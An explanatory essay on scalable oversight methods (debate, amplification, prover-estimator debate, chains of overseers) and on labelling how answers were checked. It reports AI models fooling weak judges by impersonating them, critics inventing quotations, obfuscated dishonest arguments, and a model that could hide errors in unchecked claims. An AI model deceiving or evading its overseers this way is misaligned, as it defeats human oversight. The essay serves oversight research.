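Suppose Alice claims that a large program is safe to run and supports this with three sub-claims that must all be true. Bob picks the one that looks false, Alice splits it into three more, and so on. After five steps there are 3^5 = 243 possible end points, each small enough for a person to check, and the judge sees only the one the debate reaches. If a single end point is false, picking at random would find it about once in 243 tries. But if Bob can tell at every step which branch contains the flaw,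 he can lead the judge to it. A dishonest Alice would then keep losing, so training should favour honest answers.

Checking one end point gives the judge evidence about the other 242 only because Bob could have chosen any of them. If Bob cannot find flaws, or has no reason to expose them, the judge has checked one small claim and learned almost nothing about the others.

A short debate can settle how many prime numbers there are below a billion. Alice states the total and how many of those primes are below half a billion. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. After about 30 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to quick checks could settle a very large class of problems this way, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited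 computing power.

*AI safety via debate* also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% if it did not.

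Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues expect that a model trained to predict people's verdicts will judge most debates. After training, the system can also answer questions without a debate. A developer could therefore truthfully label an answer as coming from "a system trained by debate" even if neither a person nor an opposing debater had examined it.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, also split questions into parts, but they give the person helpers instead of debaters:

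1. A person receives a hard question and thinks of useful sub-questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer them.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Software trains the model to give that answer directly, and the process repeats with the improved model.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned those, the person can give it the easy parts of slightly harder questions. If the person asks three sub-questions each time, a perfectly trained model would imitate one person after the first round and a person with three helpers after the second. After six rounds it would imitate a hierarchy of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 people, although no such team existed and each person saw only one question and three short answers.

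People may do even less than this suggests, because a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and then produces the training data. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program took the person's place on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up realistic questions.

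Amplification also leaves less to label than debate does. A debate produces a path that an auditor can read afterwards, whereas an amplified model gives only an answer, with no sub-answers on record, and may have reached it by a different route from the one used in training. The basic design also has no opponent looking for mistakes. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version that adds some scrutiny, in which a person assisted by the model inspects the model as it changes during training.

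### Why neither label fits

"Model judgment" describes the debate about the program better than "human review", because the person reviewed only one of the 243 end points. The removal test supports this label, since only that end point is left without the models' contributions. But the label would also apply if a single model had asserted all 243 claims unopposed. It omits the main reason for believing the answer, which is that an opponent stood to gain by exposing an error.

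That reason is only as good as the opponent's ability to find the error, and a debater can make errors very hard to find.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with human debaters and judges. The dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody knows. A dishonest debater claims it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so the honest debater knows that one of the two statements is false, but can't tell which without information about the factors. The same problem returns at every further split. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, but they found subtler ones for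 all the physics questions they were studying.

Their recipe is to keep choosing sub-claims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a flawed one. In both cases, one side says that a long argument is sound, the other says that it must contain a mistake, and any step the judge checks is almost certainly correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust such an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it. They expect the same limit to apply to amplification.

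### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim in the same way until a person judges the last one. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she stated, and she gains more the larger the error.

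Suppose one of three sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a one-in-three chance of being false. Alice can't reliably say which of those probabilities is too high or too low, so she gains nothing from the obfuscation.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by doubting many of their steps a little, so an honest Alice needs an argument that small doubts cannot overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each sub-claim has probability at most ε of being wrong. For an argument with three true sub-claims, ρ is 3 if the conclusion needs all three and 1.5 if any two are enough.

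Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Alice can split the claim in a way that lets Alice answer every sub-question correctly.
- That way of splitting it is ρ-stable.
- The person's verdict on the final sub-claim is correct.
- Training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice has the best strategy available against a Bob who responds as well as possible.

Alice then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. But this requires that each of the first two assumptions fail on at most a fraction ε / ρ^(d+1) of questions in a debate of d steps. For 95% guaranteed accuracy over five steps, each can fail on at most about one question in 1,100 if ρ is 1.5, and one in 73,000 if ρ is 3. No developer could easily confirm that the assumptions fail so rarely. When they do fail, the protocol tends to reject Alice's answer even if it is true, which is safer than accepting a false one.

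An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the revised version of July 2026 fixes the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol, which three of the people who found the error helped to design. Alice states an answer to every sub-claim, and Bob calculates ρ, a measure of how easily errors in those answers could change the conclusion. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more. Bob doesn't need to know which answer is false. The chance of catching a false conclusion is at least 1/ρ^d for each question, whereas the earlier guarantee was an average over many questions.

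| What the conclusion needs at each step | ρ | Chance of catching a false answer after five steps, at least |
|---|---|---|
| All three sub-claims | 3 | 1 in 243 |
| Any two of three sub-claims, with all three claimed true | 1.5 | 1 in 7.6 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 66 said to agree | About 4 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 said to agree | 50 | 1 in 312 million |

Repeating the debate raises the chance of catching a false answer. In the second row, 22 runs would catch one 95% of the time. In the first row, that would take 727 runs, so the judge would do better to read all 243 end points. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better on the same argument if its only interaction with people is asking them questions.

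### Debate with real judges

These theorems assume that the person's verdict is correct, but real judges are often wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken view of the general topic.

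Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements and answered the judge's questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having an opponent seems to help, but the percentages suggest that only about 92 people judged the main debates, so 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Panels of judges did best, reaching 65.3% with weighted votes.

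Results were mixed when models acted as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be chance. Another experiment, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), may explain part of the variation. It found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to a summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

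Kenton and colleagues went further and used debate to train a model. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions. The judge saw only the solution in one arrangement, and in the other it also saw a critique that the solver model wrote in the role of an opponent.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
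| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the final answer | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it made a much larger difference later in training. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and accuracy fell. Almost all its solutions eventually included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

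The critic also needed restraints. In early runs without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. A round of rebuttal made the judge more reliable. Two systems could both be labelled "debate" even if the critic informed the judge in one and deceived it in the other.

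An opponent may not be necessary. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together to narrow a disagreement to points the judge can check, and reports that this raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

### Chains of overseers

In nested oversight, people trust a weak model, use it to oversee a stronger one, and then use that one to oversee an even stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this process would succeed. They had models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to beat a system that resists oversight. For each game, they measured how skill in both roles rises with a model's general ability, expressed as an Elo rating, the scale used in chess.

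They then calculated the overseers' chance of bridging a 400-point gap in the best number of steps. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers in about ten of eleven comparisons.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
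| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's lead means very little, because a judge picking at random would score 50%. More encouragingly, better models made better judges but not more successful debaters.

These are projections from single games, since Engels and colleagues never ran a whole chain. They multiplied the chances of success at each step, because every step has to succeed. This assumes that failures are independent, but related models may share blind spots, and one compromised overseer could undermine every later one. A conclusion at the end of such a chain therefore needs a record of every step, because the label "overseen by a trusted model" describes only the last one.

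### Should the procedure have its own label?

The experiments are a good reason to record the procedure. Carro and colleagues' judges did better with two opposing models than with one, and whether Kenton and colleagues' critic dominated the game depended on a word limit. The labels "model judgment" and "human review" would not record either difference.

A record also lets researchers withdraw conclusions when a procedure turns out to be flawed. Let m stand for the debaters' claims, h for the person's verdict on the end point, and p for the assumption that the opponent would have exposed any error. The answer rests on m × h × p. If researchers find a mistake in the theorem behind the protocol, as they did with prover-estimator debate, they can set p to zero to find every answer that relied on p.

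The argument against adding more labels is that there would soon be too many to be useful. Four procedures, three kinds of judge (a person, a model imitating one, or another model) and two ways of using the procedure (for this answer or only in training) already make 24 labels. Few readers would learn them, and most labels would cover too few cases for anyone to measure how often the labeled conclusions were wrong. An impressive name could also mislead readers. "Verified by debate" sounds much better than "model judgment", so a developer would have a reason to stage debates against a weak opponent to get that label.

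Keeping the three method labels and recording the procedure in a separate field avoids most of this, much as GRADE separates the type of study from the certainty of the evidence. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method label | Model judgment, with human review of one end point |
| Procedure | Debate, five steps, critic limited to 100 words |
| Used for this answer? | Yes |
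| What the person saw | 1 of 243 end points |
| Main assumption | The critic can find a false sub-claim |
| Test of that assumption | The critic led the judge to 31 of 40 planted errors |

The last row is the most informative, because without it p is only an untested assumption. Even this test may overstate the critic's ability to find errors, since a planted error is probably easier to find than one that a capable debater has hidden.

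The record should also cover anything a model writes after the debate. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) addresses reports that overstate the agreement reached in the debate by measuring the share of each report's sentences that the transcript and agreed premises support. Gemini 3.1 Pro decides which sentences are supported, so the score is also a model judgment.

### Choosing which claims people check

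Even outside debate, labels can help people decide which claims to check when they can't check them all. The simplest policy is to check at random. If a fraction f of the claims is wrong, the chance that k random checks catch at least one error is 1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of claims that are wrong | 20 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |

The 64% figure assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer recognises only 31% of them, as in the hardest cases of the greenhouse-gas experiment, the figure falls to 27%.

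Random checks can also catch errors but miss the ones that matter. Suppose a report contains 1,000 claims, of which 5% are wrong, and its main conclusion depends on 20 particular claims, one of which is wrong. Checking 20 claims at random has a 64% chance of catching at least one error, but only a 2% chance of catching the one that affects the conclusion. Checking the 20 claims the conclusion depends on is certain to include that one.

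The method labels narrow the choice further. If 12 of the 20 claims came from deterministic checks, software can rerun those checks, and a person only has to confirm once that each program tests the right condition. If three more claims already had a blind human review, a person should review the remaining five first, because they rest on a model's judgment alone.

Some claims matter only in combination. Suppose a conclusion needs claim a and either b or c, where b and c come from different evidence. It loses its support if a is wrong, or if b and c are both wrong. Li and colleagues' method gives each claim a weight so that every such set of errors has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the overall total as small as possible. Here a gets 1 and b and c can get ½ each, for a total of 2, so half the checks should go to a and a quarter to each of the others. If the conclusion has lost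 its support, a single check chosen at random in these proportions has at least a 50% chance of finding a false claim. If software can confirm a, one human check of either b or c is enough to detect a loss of support, because both would have to be wrong.

Those weights work wherever the errors are, but shifting checks away from claims with reassuring labels gives up that protection. A model that learned the policy could put its errors in claims that nobody checks. Directed checks also require a complete record of what the conclusion depends on, and they can't show how often claims are wrong overall. A developer who can make 100 checks might therefore direct 80 and choose the other 20 at random. The random checks would have a 64% chance of finding at least one case of a problem that affected 5% of all claims.

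Choosing which claims to check doesn't help when an argument depends on every claim. If one step in such a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 100 steps will find the error about 10% of the time, unless something indicates where it is. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem again. A reviewer can check nearly every step, or ask for a different argument that a single mistake could not overturn.
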